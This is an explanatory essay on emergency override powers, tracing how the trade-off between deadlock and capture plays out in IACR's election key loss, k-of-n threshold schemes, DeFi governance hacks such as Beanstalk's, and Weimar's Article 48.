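# Emergency override powers: how the way out of a deadlocked approval rule can become a way to seize control

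## What is an emergency override, and why do approval rules need one?

An emergency override is a power to act without the approvals that a rule normally requires, once someone has declared an emergency. Such powers exist in constitutions, hospital record systems, software companies and blockchain networks. An approval rule sets out whose agreement people need before they may change a system, law or policy. Approval rules guard against the misuse of power by a small group acting alone. But they also let a few people who are absent, careless or obstinate hold up an action that everyone else needs, and sometimes the rules include no way around those people.

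The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the learned society behind the main academic conferences on cryptography, was in that position in November 2025. It had just held an online election for three directors and four officers, with voting from 13 October to 14 November (IACR, 2025). The electorate is small, with 645 votes counted when the same posts last came up (IACR, 2022). The election ran on Helios, a web-based voting system that keeps every ballot encrypted. This type of encryption lets the organisers add up the ballots without opening any of them, so they need to decrypt only the total (Security Cryptography Whatever, *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard*, podcast, 2025).

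The three members of the election committee acted as trustees. Each held one share of the key, and Helios needed a contribution from all three to decrypt the total. Two trustees supplied theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his share through what IACR (2025), in its statement of 21 November, called an honest human mistake. The encrypted ballots were intact, but nobody could read the result.

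With the approval of the association's Board, the committee voided the election and started a new one the same day with the same candidates and electoral roll. The second vote ran until 20 December. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the sitting president, replaced him. The committee also promised its trustees a written procedure and changed the rule for the key so that two of the three shares would be enough. The second vote evidently produced a result, since a copy of IACR's board page lists Allison Bishop, until then the vice president, as president for 2026 to 2028.

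### Thresholds, deadlock and capture

Such a rule is usually written k-of-n, meaning that any k of the n approvers must agree. The number k is the threshold. IACR went from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3.

The standard way to build a k-of-n rule into a key comes from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). For a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each participant receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two participants can draw the line and read off the secret. One participant alone cannot rule out any value of the secret, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. For a higher threshold, a polynomial of degree k − 1 replaces the line. Any k points determine the polynomial, but k − 1 points give no information about where it crosses the axis. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) describe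 threshold decryption in the same terms, with full power at the threshold and no information one share below it.

A k-of-n rule can fail in two ways. In a deadlock, a needed change fails because the approvers cannot reach the threshold. In a capture, a person or faction gains enough approvals to make changes that the rule was meant to prevent. Capture takes k corrupt approvers, while deadlock takes n − k + 1 missing ones, since that leaves only k − 1. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so if n stays fixed, raising k by one means that capture takes one more person and deadlock takes one fewer.

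In Shamir's example of a company that requires three executives to sign jointly, a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices to forge the company's signature. But Shamir also warned that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that "can paralyze the activities of the group". As a robust compromise, he suggested issuing n = 2k − 1 shares, any k of which can recover the key. The group can then lose k − 1 shares and still recover the key, while a thief who obtains k − 1 of the remaining shares cannot. The smallest useful case is 2-of-3, the rule that IACR adopted 46 years later.

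To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that each approver has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable and a separate 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the other approvers.

| Rule | Missing approvers that cause deadlock | Corrupt approvers that suffice for capture | Chance of deadlock | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
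| 3-of-3 | 1 | 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, IACR's change cuts the risk of deadlock about twentyfold and raises the risk of capture almost sixtyfold, though from a very low base. Capture here means only that colluding trustees could find out how people voted. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) explain that designers of verifiable election systems divide the power to decrypt among trustees to protect the privacy of votes, and use other mechanisms to show that the count is right. IACR had defended its old arrangement on the ground that no two trustees could collude. A 2-of-3 rule gives up that protection, a concern one reader raised in a question in the comments on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025).

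Another reader there proposed five trustees with a threshold of three. That rule again stops two colluding trustees from acting alone, and it still works if two keys are lost. If adding approvers reduces both risks at once, why would anyone need an override rather than a bigger committee?

One reason is that the last row of the table holds only if approvers fail independently, and a war, a network outage or a badly worded instruction can remove several on the same day. Bigger committees also need more people to understand the job, and Benaloh and colleagues observe that human trustees rarely have a clear idea of their responsibilities. Software can also limit the choice of threshold. The speakers on Security Cryptography Whatever point out that Helios itself did not support thresholds lower than the full number of trustees, although modified versions did.

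A lost key is the mildest form of deadlock. Approvers may be present and healthy but unwilling, because they dispute the facts or benefit from delay. They may all be willing but too slow to respond to a fire or an invasion. Under a threshold rule, each of these cases counts simply as a missing approval. The threshold could be set low enough to handle the worst of them, but it would then stay that low every day, even when the only people who want quick approval are those the rule exists to stop. An override is an attempt to lower the threshold only when needed.

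### The five parts of an override

A full description of an override includes who declares the emergency, what event or finding makes the override available (the trigger), what the people who hold the power may then do, for how long, and who can end it.

An office building's doors might open only with a staff badge, except when the fire alarm releases the locks. Anyone can declare an emergency by breaking the glass at an alarm point, and a smoke detector can also trigger the alarm. The system responds to smoke, heat or broken glass, but cannot confirm that there is a fire. People may then pass through the doors without a badge, but the alarm does not open the safe. The doors stay unlocked until someone resets the alarm panel, which the building's rules allow only the fire warden or the fire brigade to do.

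A burglar can also break the glass. The details of the five parts are most of what makes this risk tolerable. The alarm is loud enough to draw other people, the fire brigade arrives within minutes and ends the emergency even if the person who declared it disagrees, and the safe stays shut throughout. If the alarm were silent, or if it opened the safe along with the doors, the device would be very useful to a burglar.

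An override rule can easily leave out one of its parts. In the version of IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025) drawn up for approval that October, the vice president becomes acting president if the president dies, becomes incapacitated, resigns or is expelled. The bylaws fix the extent of the acting president's power and end it at the next regular election. Expulsion requires three-fourths of the full Board, but no article names the person or body that decides whether the president is incapacitated. That gap may never matter in a learned society, but in a government, whoever decides that the trigger has occurred holds a large part of the power.

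Overrides differ in what they allow, and four kinds recur:

- A pause power allows its holder to stop or freeze a system without changing how it works when it resumes.
- Temporary access opens something to a person who normally may not see or use it, as when a doctor opens the record of another doctor's patient in a crisis.
- Temporary law-making allows an executive to issue rules that would normally have to pass a parliament, as the German president could under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution.
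- A waiver removes the need for one particular approval and leaves the rest of the rules in force.

IACR's bylaws require the members' prior approval for any substantial change to the voting system, but they waive this requirement if the association goes back to the paper ballots it used until 2008. The association can use this waiver at any time, even without an emergency. The waiver is safe because it only lets the Board return to a system that the members already know. It could not have recovered the votes locked inside Helios, but it meant that the association would always have a lawful way to hold another election.

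### Fast procedures and broken rules

A fast procedure differs from an override because it shortens the wait but keeps the required approvals. IACR's Board, for example, normally decides by majority at a meeting, where the quorum is more than two-thirds of its members. Between meetings it may decide by post, telephone or electronic means, but then it needs a majority of all its members. A majority at a meeting that barely meets the quorum can be little more than a third of the Board. The faster route can therefore require more approvals, so claiming urgency doesn't help anyone trying to capture the Board.

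An override skips the required approvals, as plain rule-breaking does, but a rule permits it. If the election committee had declared the sitting officers re-elected, it would have broken the bylaws, under which the ballots cast decide the result, even if its intentions were good. With an override, the group has used its normal procedure to agree in advance to be bound by certain acts done without that procedure. The people affected can then check whether the right person declared the emergency, whether the trigger had occurred, and whether the power ended when it should have.

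The rerun of the election falls between the two. The October text has no article on failed elections, and it requires the committee to send out ballots by 31 October, three weeks before the second vote opened. It also doesn't define a "substantial change to the voting system", so a member could have argued that moving from three key shares to two was such a change and needed the members' consent. The committee acted in public, obtained the Board's approval and was plainly trying to let the members choose. But it was improvising, and a committee that wanted to get rid of an inconvenient result could have justified a rerun in much the same words, which is a good reason to write overrides down before anyone needs them.

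Writing an override into the rules also creates a risk. Suppose that IACR had kept its 3-of-3 rule and left a sealed copy of every share with a lawyer, who was to release a copy whenever the committee reported a loss. Yung's mistake would have delayed the association by an afternoon. But the lawyer, holding copies of all three shares, could have opened the ballots alone even if no one had lost a share. The effective threshold, the smallest number of people who can bring about a change by any available route, would have fallen from three to one, while the official threshold remained 3-of-3.

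An emergency override has to work when people are frightened, short of time and perhaps out of contact with one another, but it should not also be the easiest way to take control. This problem arises in all the constitutions, hospitals, blockchains and AI companies that have adopted overrides.

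## How does an emergency route change the protection that the normal rule gives?

Every override raises the problem of the lawyer with the sealed key shares. People who want to capture a system can take the easiest route to the act they want, even if its designers had a different route in mind. The system is therefore only as hard to capture as that easiest route, and strengthening the other routes won't protect it.

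Designers have to make this comparison separately for each act, because a route may permit some acts and not others. They also have to consider the money, time and risk of discovery that each route involves for an attacker. The effective threshold counts only people, so a route that requires more votes can still be easier.

### A worked example

Suppose that nine of twelve approvers must agree to any change. Each supports a legitimate change with probability 0.8 and is corruptible with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least nine support a legitimate change is the sum of the binomial probabilities of exactly nine, ten, eleven and twelve supporters. The multipliers 220, 66 and 12 in this sum are the numbers of ways to choose nine, ten and eleven people from twelve.

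220 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2³ + 66 × 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2² + 12 × 0.8¹¹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹² = 0.2362 + 0.2835 + 0.2062 + 0.0687 = 0.7946

The change therefore fails about 20.5 per cent of the time. The chance of capture is the same sum with 0.1 in place of 0.8 and 0.9 in place of 0.2:

220 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9³ + 66 × 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9² + 12 × 0.1¹¹ × 0.9 + 0.1¹² ≈ 0.000000166

That is about 1.7 in 10 million. Capture is hardly a worry, but losing one legitimate change in five is, so the members set up a separate emergency panel of five people. Any three of them can do everything that the nine can do, and the panel members have the same probabilities as the approvers. The panel supports a legitimate change with probability

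10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.9421

and so fails 5.8 per cent of the time. A legitimate change now fails only if both bodies fail, which happens with probability 0.2054 × 0.0579, or about 1.2 per cent. But an attacker now needs only three corrupt panel members:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

The panel cuts the failure rate by a factor of 17 and multiplies the chance of capture by about 50,000. The members could have done better by lowering the ordinary threshold.

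| Arrangement | Legitimate change fails | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| 9-of-12 | 20.5% | 0.000017% |
| 9-of-12 plus a 3-of-5 panel with full powers | 1.2% | 0.86% |
| 7-of-12 | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 6-of-12 | 0.4% | 0.05% |

A 6-of-12 rule with no panel fails a third as often as the arrangement with the panel, and attackers capture it about a sixteenth as often. A panel may still be worth having, because five people can meet faster than twelve and its designers expect a trigger to keep it inactive most of the time. But to match the 6-of-12 rule on capture, the trigger would have to block a corrupt panel about fifteen times in sixteen.

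Independence is a generous assumption, especially for the 9-of-12 rule, whose tiny chance of capture comes from multiplying 0.1 by itself at least nine times. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single cause, such as a shared employer or a flaw in software they all use, puts everyone under the attacker's control. The chance of capturing the nine is then about one in a thousand, roughly 6,000 times the earlier figure, and adding the panel makes capture about ten times more likely instead of 50,000 times. Assuming independence also makes the panel look more effective, because the failure rate of 1.2 per cent holds only if the panel's doubts are unrelated to the approvers' doubts. If the panel refuses only changes that the twelve have also failed to pass, the rate is 5.8 per cent.

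Attackers can also obtain approvals without corrupting anyone. Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member Security Council that could use its powers with two approvals. On 1 April 2026 an attacker took over the council's administrative powers, according to a company statement reported in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana* (Garcia, 2026). The attacker had used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign the necessary transactions in advance, according to the security firm BlockSec (2026). The preparations took weeks, but Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* reports that the attacker gained control within minutes on the day and then removed the withdrawal limits. Drift later put the loss at $295 million and blamed a group associated with the North Korean government, according to PYMNTS's *Drift Issues Bounty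 on $295 Million Stolen in DeFi Hack* (2026). Because one campaign obtained both signatures, a calculation that treated them as independent would have badly understated the risk.

### When deadlock is the trigger

Deadlock is an obvious trigger because the panel exists to resolve it. Under 9-of-12, four people can block a change. Suppose the five panel members are also among the twelve, and three of the four blockers are on the panel. The four refuse to approve something the organisation can't do without, such as a budget or a security repair. The deadlock activates the panel, where the three blockers have enough votes to decide, so four people can do what normally takes nine.

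A rule that counts any failed vote as a deadlock is weaker still. Three corrupt panel members can propose something outrageous, wait for the honest approvers to reject it, as they should, and then take the rejection to the panel as a deadlock.

With this trigger, raising the ordinary threshold can make capture easier, even though members who fear capture may want to raise it. At 11-of-12, two people can block a decision. The panel still needs three votes, so three people can create the deadlock and exploit it, compared with four at 9-of-12.

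| Ordinary threshold | People needed to block | Smallest group that can block and then use the panel | Legitimate change fails the ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-of-12 | 6 | 6 | 1.9% |
| 9-of-12 | 4 | 4 | 20.5% |
| 10-of-12 | 3 | 3 | 44.2% |
| 11-of-12 | 2 | 3 | 72.5% |

No choice of threshold avoids this. With twelve approvers, the number needed to pass a change and the number needed to block one always add up to 13, so the smaller is at most six. An attacker who can profit from either passing or blocking therefore needs at most six of the twelve, provided that enough of those approvers sit on the panel.

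Choosing the panel from outside the twelve helps, because the attacker then needs four blockers and three panel members, seven people in all. But a corrupt panel may not need blockers if it can wait for a deadlock, since on the figures above one legitimate change in five deadlocks without any plot.

An override triggered by deadlock also changes people's incentives. Without an override, deadlock hurts everyone who needs a decision, so they have a reason to compromise. Once deadlock sends the decision to a panel, those who control the panel gain by refusing to compromise. They can refuse without losing respect, because an approver trying to create an emergency looks much like one with honest doubts.

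Other approvers may also welcome the deadlock, because abstaining lets them leave a painful measure to the panel and criticise it afterwards, instead of having to answer for voting for it. Parties in Weimar's deadlocked parliament similarly left unpopular measures to presidential decrees. If the prospect of the panel stepping in lowers each approver's probability of supporting a legitimate change only from 0.8 to 0.7, the failure rate of the 9-of-12 rule rises from 20.5 to about 51 per cent. The panel would then be taking about half the decisions, although nobody had voted to give it that role.

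### What happens without an override

A system with no lawful override may still be overridden unlawfully. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. A thief exploited a flaw in its code to take about $50 million, and its rules provided no way to get the money back. Most of the Ethereum community then adopted a new version of the blockchain that undid the theft (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024, *SoK*). Others objected and kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. In practice, whether a transaction could be reversed depended on how many people would go along with it, and nobody knew that number beforehand.

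Other systems had to bargain with their attackers. In March 2023, an attacker drained $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending protocol whose administrators had no immediate override, and its users depended on negotiations to get the funds back. In November 2023, the members of Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned investment project, faced an attacker who had bought enough votes to take its remaining assets. The only proposal that could stop him would have locked those assets away forever. Feichtinger and colleagues report that he withdrew in return for about $10,000. The members then handed control to a group of former contributors.

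These cases are a good argument for having some override, but not for giving a small panel full powers. Supporters of rewriting Ethereum's history had to persuade most of a large community in public, which an attacker would find much harder than winning over three people in private. So although the unlawful route is slow, divisive and unpredictable, it can be harder to capture than a small panel.

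Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, try to weigh the two sides in a formula:

expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over each kind of incident, of its probability × (time to contain it × damage per unit of time + disruption to others)

Having an emergency power reduces trust even if nobody ever uses it, but the power could also prevent large losses. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that emergency powers could in principle have applied to 601 of them, which cost $9.6 billion. In 52 cases with verified details, small groups of keyholders contained the damage in a median of about 30 minutes, while committees needed roughly 60 to 90 minutes and full votes took days or weeks.

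However, the formula gives an incident the same probability whichever override the designers choose, so it never treats a three-person panel as making an attack more likely. It can account for the danger of capture only through the standing cost, which Elem and Talmon express as a discount on the system's market value, adjusted for the tone of posts on forums and Twitter. That discount is a poor measure of how easily someone could steal the keys. Unless designers add the risk of capture themselves, the formula will tend to favour the fastest and smallest group.

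### When an override still improves matters

An override can reduce deadlock without adding an easy way to seize control if its scope is narrow, its trigger does not depend on the people who gain from it, its effects are delayed, and others can reverse them.

Narrow scope works because anyone who captures the panel gains only the panel's powers. The organisation behind ENS, a naming system for Ethereum addresses, is vulnerable to malicious proposals because few members vote and the treasury is large, so it has a security council to protect against them. ENS's *Security council* specifies that the council cannot propose or amend anything. A corrupt council could obstruct the members, but it couldn't award itself the treasury. Restricting a panel to pausing the system limits a captured panel in the same way. A narrow power need not be much less effective, since Elem and Talmon found that actions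 against single accounts or features contained incidents at least as well as broader ones and were slightly faster at the median.

An emergency trigger is independent if the people who would hold the power can't create or certify the emergency. Deadlock isn't an independent trigger when members of the emergency panel also vote in the ordinary body. If the worry is absent approvers, the members can often replace them and do without a panel. Lewellen, a co-author of guidance from the security company OpenZeppelin, describes a mechanism of this kind at Optimism, an Ethereum-based network. Inactive council members can be removed, but approval still requires 75 per cent of those who remain. Under a 9-of-12 rule, removing four missing members would leave a 6-of-8 rule. The remaining eight could act again, and an attacker would still have to win over six of them.

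Delay gives people time to notice a bad decision and resist it. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) describes how researchers warned the team behind Maker, a large lending protocol, that an attacker could seize it by acquiring enough votes. They then warned that flash loans made this more likely. A flash loan lets someone who owns nothing of value borrow an enormous sum, provided they repay it within the same blockchain transaction. Three days after the warning about flash loans, Maker announced a 24-hour delay before approved changes took effect.

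A delay protects users only if they can leave before it ends. dYdX, a trading platform, gave any three of its five signers full power to change the code, the same 3-of-5 rule as the imaginary panel. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) points out that three rogue signers could hijack the whole system, and that a 48-hour delay before upgrades helps only if users can force a withdrawal in less than 48 hours. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 rollups, networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and record the results on it. In about 86 per cent, the operators could change the code at once, giving users no time to leave first.

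But a day's delay makes an override useless against a theft that takes minutes. Taiko, another rollup, therefore requires more approvals for emergency changes instead. According to L2BEAT's *Security councils in practice*, five of Taiko's nine council members can approve an ordinary upgrade, which then faces a delay and a possible veto by token holders. An emergency upgrade skips the delay but needs seven members, so an attacker who claims an emergency needs two more accomplices. This protection is weaker because the members are not fully independent. Taiko's own team chose all nine, and some are its employees.

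Reversibility matters most when the override has to be both fast and broad. If a panel's decision lapses unless the ordinary approvers confirm it, a captured panel gains only a few days of control. This gives little protection if the panel sends money to a stranger, because the payment may be impossible to recover.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk was a protocol on Ethereum that issued a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar. Users who deposited assets received votes, called Stalk, and could propose changes to the program that held everyone's deposits. According to its documentation, which Beanstalk revised after the attack, users need time to consider a proposal, but the protocol must also be quick to upgrade in an emergency.

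According to the rules that the protocol's developers published two months after the attack, an ordinary proposal needed more than half of all Stalk at the end of seven days. The emergency route let a proposal take effect as soon as 24 hours after submission if more than two-thirds of the votes supported it. InfiniteSn4ke's *Governance Hacking* (2022) notes that the pre-attack whitepaper included no further check after that, and concludes that the designers had prioritized speed.

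The emergency route was harder on paper because it required a larger majority, but nobody had to declare or show that there was an emergency. As *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains, voters also didn't have to hold their votes for any length of time before using them. The 24-hour wait applied only to the proposal, and the program could be changed as soon as the vote was won.

On 17 April 2022 an attacker took advantage of this. After the 24 hours had passed, the attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes for an instant, approved a proposal that moved the protocol's assets, and repaid the loan. The proposal's text had described it as a donation to Ukraine. Feichtinger and colleagues put the total damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the developers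 at Beanstalk Farms, reports that about $77 million was stolen in users' assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens. The developers shut off voting and paused the protocol, but only after the money had gone.

In effect, one person with access to a very large loan could meet the threshold. The emergency route let that person turn borrowed votes into control before the loan fell due. But the theft also depended on the rule that let newly acquired votes count at once. A two-thirds vote among long-standing holders would have been much harder to capture, so the case doesn't show that every fast route is unsafe. This route met none of the four conditions: it had full powers, no independent trigger, no delay after the decision and no way to recover the assets. The danger was already known, because Maker had been warned about flash loans two years earlier.

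After the redesign in June, people again had to act before a vote could change the program. Under Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022), only a group of keyholders could carry out a change, at first with five of seven signatures and later with five of nine. Voting power depended on the Stalk each person held when a proposal was made, so Stalk borrowed afterwards did not count. The 24-hour route remained and still required a two-thirds majority, but the signers first had to check that the code matched its description.

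This closed the route that the attacker had used and created a smaller emergency body. Five signers could pause the protocol or make a minor repair without a vote if they told the public. Only the written procedure limited them to those actions, because five signatures were now technically enough to replace any part of the program. The developers could hold at most four keys, one short of control. But the protocol's founders, known collectively as Publius, chose all the signers, who were anonymous even to one another. The signers' independence therefore depended largely on the founders' judgement.

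Beanstalk then drifted towards deadlock. An ordinary change still needed the support of more than half of all Stalk, so a holder who stopped voting had the same effect as one who voted against. Low turnout is common. In the organisations that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, holders voted with an average of only 5 per cent of all tokens. In May 2024, Weintraub and Sanderson warned in *BIP-47* that if Beanstalk waited until no proposal could pass, nobody would be able to upgrade it.

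They solved this by lowering the ordinary threshold while there were still enough active voters to approve the change. A proposal would pass if its support exceeded either half of all Stalk or one-third of all Stalk plus the amount voting against. Of the votes cast, 98.7 per cent were in favour. Since then, an unopposed proposal has needed only a third of the Stalk, but opponents with a sixth can raise the requirement back to half.

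## How did Article 48 of the Weimar constitution become a route to dictatorship?

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which came into force in August 1919, gave the president of Germany's first democracy an emergency override that parliament could reverse at any time by a simple majority. It replaced an 1851 Prussian law that had put army commanders in charge of policing and censorship during the First World War. Stibbe (2024), in *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years*, reports that Hugo Preuß, the liberal lawyer mainly responsible for the article, had the support of most of the constituent assembly, including leading Social Democrats who had strongly opposed the old law.

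### What the president could do

If public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the measures necessary to restore them and could use the army. He could also temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, free expression, free assembly, free association, and property. A separate paragraph let him use troops against any German state that failed in its duties to the Reich (the national state).

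The president judged for himself whether an emergency existed. His orders needed the signature of the chancellor, who headed the government, or of another minister, but the president appointed the chancellor. Article 48 set no time limit on emergency measures, but the president had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, of each one without delay and revoke it if the Reichstag demanded. The article's last paragraph left the details to an ordinary law, which could have set a time limit or defined a "measure", but the Reichstag never passed one.

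Article 25 undermined the Reichstag's check by allowing the president to dissolve the Reichstag. He could do so only once for the same reason, but this did little to restrain him, because he wrote the reasons himself. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* describes him as able to call new elections at will. An election had to follow within sixty days, and the new Reichstag had to meet within thirty days of the election, so for up to three months nobody could demand the end of an emergency decree. During that time, making law effectively required only the president and a chancellor of his choice.

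### The dispute over the limits

Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the standard commentary on the constitution, thought the president could override only the seven rights named in Article 48, because otherwise the drafters would have had no reason to name them. Carl Schmitt and Erwin Jacobi, both law professors, challenged this view in 1924 at the first annual conference of German constitutional lawyers, in Jena. According to *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010), they argued that the president could depart from the constitution's rule-of-law provisions if necessary to save its "political substance".

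They read the article as giving the president two powers. He could temporarily suspend the seven rights altogether, and he could also take whatever particular measures the situation required, even if they conflicted with other articles. This matched existing practice, since the first president had issued economic decrees that went far beyond suspending rights. But "political substance" has no agreed content, so the person who decides what it is also decides which articles to sacrifice for it.

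This argument rests on a distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictators that Schmitt had drawn in a 1921 book. A commissarial dictator is commissioned under an existing constitution and breaks some of its rules for a time to restore the conditions in which all of them can apply again, as a Roman dictator did during a term of at most six months. A sovereign dictator sets out to replace the existing order and acts in the name of a constitution that does not exist yet. *Dictatorship* (Schmitt, 1926) gives two examples, the French National Assembly of 1848 and a revolutionary party that seizes the state in the name of the people's true will. Such a party promises to rule only until the people can express that will freely, but it decides for itself when that time has come.

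Schmitt held that only commissarial dictatorship, which is temporary, is conceivable while a constitution is in force, however extensive the dictator's powers. This distinction is little help to a parliament during an emergency, because both kinds of dictator can sign the same decrees, and parliament finds out only later whether the power ends. *Sobre la dictadura* traces how, from 1929, Schmitt also broadened his reading of Article 48 by widening the notion of public order that the president was entitled to protect. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933.

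### Ebert's emergencies

Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was president from 1919 to 1925, used the power often. Stibbe reports fifty emergency decrees in 1919, some of them under a provisional law that preceded Article 48, and seventy more from 1920 to 1923. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum counts 63 uses in 1923 and 1924 alone. Both sources cover 1923, so their figures cannot be added together. According to German History in Documents and Images, the framers expected the article to be used only in the rarest cases. If so, Ebert was using it more often than they intended within months.

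Ebert's use of Article 48 is easiest to defend in the autumn of 1923. Foreign troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, and hyperinflation had made the currency worthless. There were rumours of communist unrest, and Bavaria had handed power to Gustav von Kahr, an ultra-conservative. On 26 September Ebert declared a military emergency throughout the country. He gave executive power first to the defence minister and later to the head of the army, Hans von Seeckt. Some of the men around Seeckt had hoped to use Article 48 to set up a dictatorship backed by the army, but Seeckt himself asked for the emergency to end, and it ended in February 1924.

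This use of Article 48 was a commissarial dictatorship in Schmitt's sense, although the government did not treat all threats alike. The army removed left-wing governments in Saxony and Thuringia but took no similar action against Kahr, and the Social Democrats left the national cabinet in protest.

Much of the economic rescue relied on enabling acts, by which parliament lends the cabinet its power to make law. The Reichstag passed two in late 1923, each with a two-thirds majority. The cabinet issued 45 decrees in three weeks under the first and 68 in about ten weeks under the second. The Reichstag could repeal either act at any time. The second act also forbade any departure from the constitution and required the cabinet to consult a committee of fifteen deputies before issuing a decree.

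Stibbe argues that these acts strengthened parliament, because the cabinet's power came from parliament and stayed under its supervision. He sees them as closer to West Germany's emergency laws of 1968 than to Hitler's Enabling Act. But the threat of dissolution already influenced how deputies voted. Eduard Bernstein, a veteran Social Democrat, defended his party's support for the second act by arguing that the only alternative was dissolution and government under Article 48. Ebert dissolved the Reichstag in March 1924, when a majority of deputies refused to leave the resulting decrees unchanged.

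### July 1930: the Reichstag uses its check

The last coalition with a parliamentary majority collapsed on 27 March 1930. Paul von Hindenburg, the conservative former general who had succeeded Ebert as president, then appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor. Brüning's cabinet had no majority, but Hindenburg had promised to support it with emergency decrees.

In July Brüning asked the Reichstag for tax increases to cover a budget deficit. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930* records that the Reichstag rejected his bill on 16 July by 256 votes to 193, and that Hindenburg put a modified version into force under Article 48. Two days later the Reichstag voted by 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Hindenburg immediately dissolved the Reichstag, and the government then reissued the measures by decree, with further changes.

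The deputies voted to annul the president's decree, as Article 48 allowed. The president then used his power to dissolve the Reichstag and issued a new decree, which nobody could annul until the next Reichstag met in October.

The trigger for Article 48 was also weak. Germany was in a real economic crisis, with nearly three million unemployed people receiving relief (Pollock, 1930, *The German Reichstag Elections of 1930*). But Brüning turned to Article 48 because the Reichstag had refused his bill, so in practice the lost vote was the trigger. Without Article 48, he would have had to win over 32 opponents or resign. In his defence, the parties that voted against him ranged from Communists to Nazis and could not have agreed on a budget of their own.

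The election of 14 September made a majority still harder to find. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. Pollock noted that they and the Nationalists, the older party of the anti-republican right, together had 148 seats, hardly more than the 143 they had won in May 1924. He wondered why the protest should be any greater than in the dark days after the inflation. But the Nazis were now the larger of the two parties, whereas in 1924 they had won 33 of those seats and the Nationalists 110.

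### December 1930: the threat is enough

During the campaign the Social Democrats had attacked Brüning severely for using Article 48. But on 6 December they voted against repealing several new austerity decrees that Hindenburg had signed under the article on 1 December. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930* explains that repeal could have led to another dissolution. The Social Democrats had also negotiated some benefits for workers, such as exempting unemployed people from a health insurance charge.

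The Social Democrats held the deciding votes. The Nazis, Communists and Nationalists together had 225 of the 577 seats in the Reichstag, 64 short of a majority, and the Social Democrats had 143. The Social Democrats could have ended the decrees by voting with those parties, but they did not because they expected another election to help the Nazis. Hindenburg therefore kept his decrees without having to dissolve the Reichstag.

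Parliament gave weak consent at best. It was free to repeal the decrees and chose not to, but deputies expected that voting no would cost them their seats and produce a worse parliament. The arrangement also became the normal way to govern. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider 1953) counts both emergency decrees and laws passed by parliament, but gives no number of decrees for 1930. German textbooks often repeat a slightly different count.

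| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees (Schneider) | Emergency decrees (common textbook count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | not given | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 42 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 60 | 66 |

On either count, decrees overtook laws in 1931 and had almost replaced them by 1932. The figures probably understate the change because, as Schneider observes, the decrees increasingly authorised the cabinet to write further rules, some of which could amend the decrees themselves.

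### 1932: Prussia and the empty parliament

Brüning resigned on 30 May 1932 after losing Hindenburg's confidence. His successor, Franz von Papen, had almost no support in the Reichstag, which Hindenburg dissolved within days. On 20 July Papen used a decree under Article 48 to dismiss the government of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived, and to take control of the state himself as commissioner. A coalition led by the Social Democrats had governed Prussia and commanded its large police force. Papen claimed that the Prussian government was unable or unwilling to control political violence, though a month earlier he had lifted the national ban on the SA, the Nazis' private army.

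The magazine Justice calls this an unprecedented attack on an elected state government, although Ebert's use of the army in Saxony was a partial precedent. Prussia's ministers went to court rather than resist by force. They took their case to the State Court in Leipzig, which settled disputes between the Reich and the states. Anschütz argued for them, and Schmitt and Jacobi, the two speakers from Jena, appeared for the Reich.

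The court ruled on 25 October, three months after the takeover. It allowed the commissioner to exercise the state's executive powers temporarily, but held that he could not cast Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat, the chamber in which the state governments took part in national law-making. The judges explained that the Reichsrat existed to give the states a voice independent of the Reich, and a commissioner depended on the Reich. The old ministers therefore kept their Reichsrat votes but lost control of the police. On 6 February 1933, a week after Hitler became chancellor, Hindenburg took away those votes by another decree. Schneider reports that the ministers went back to the court, but the case lapsed when they gave up their offices in March.

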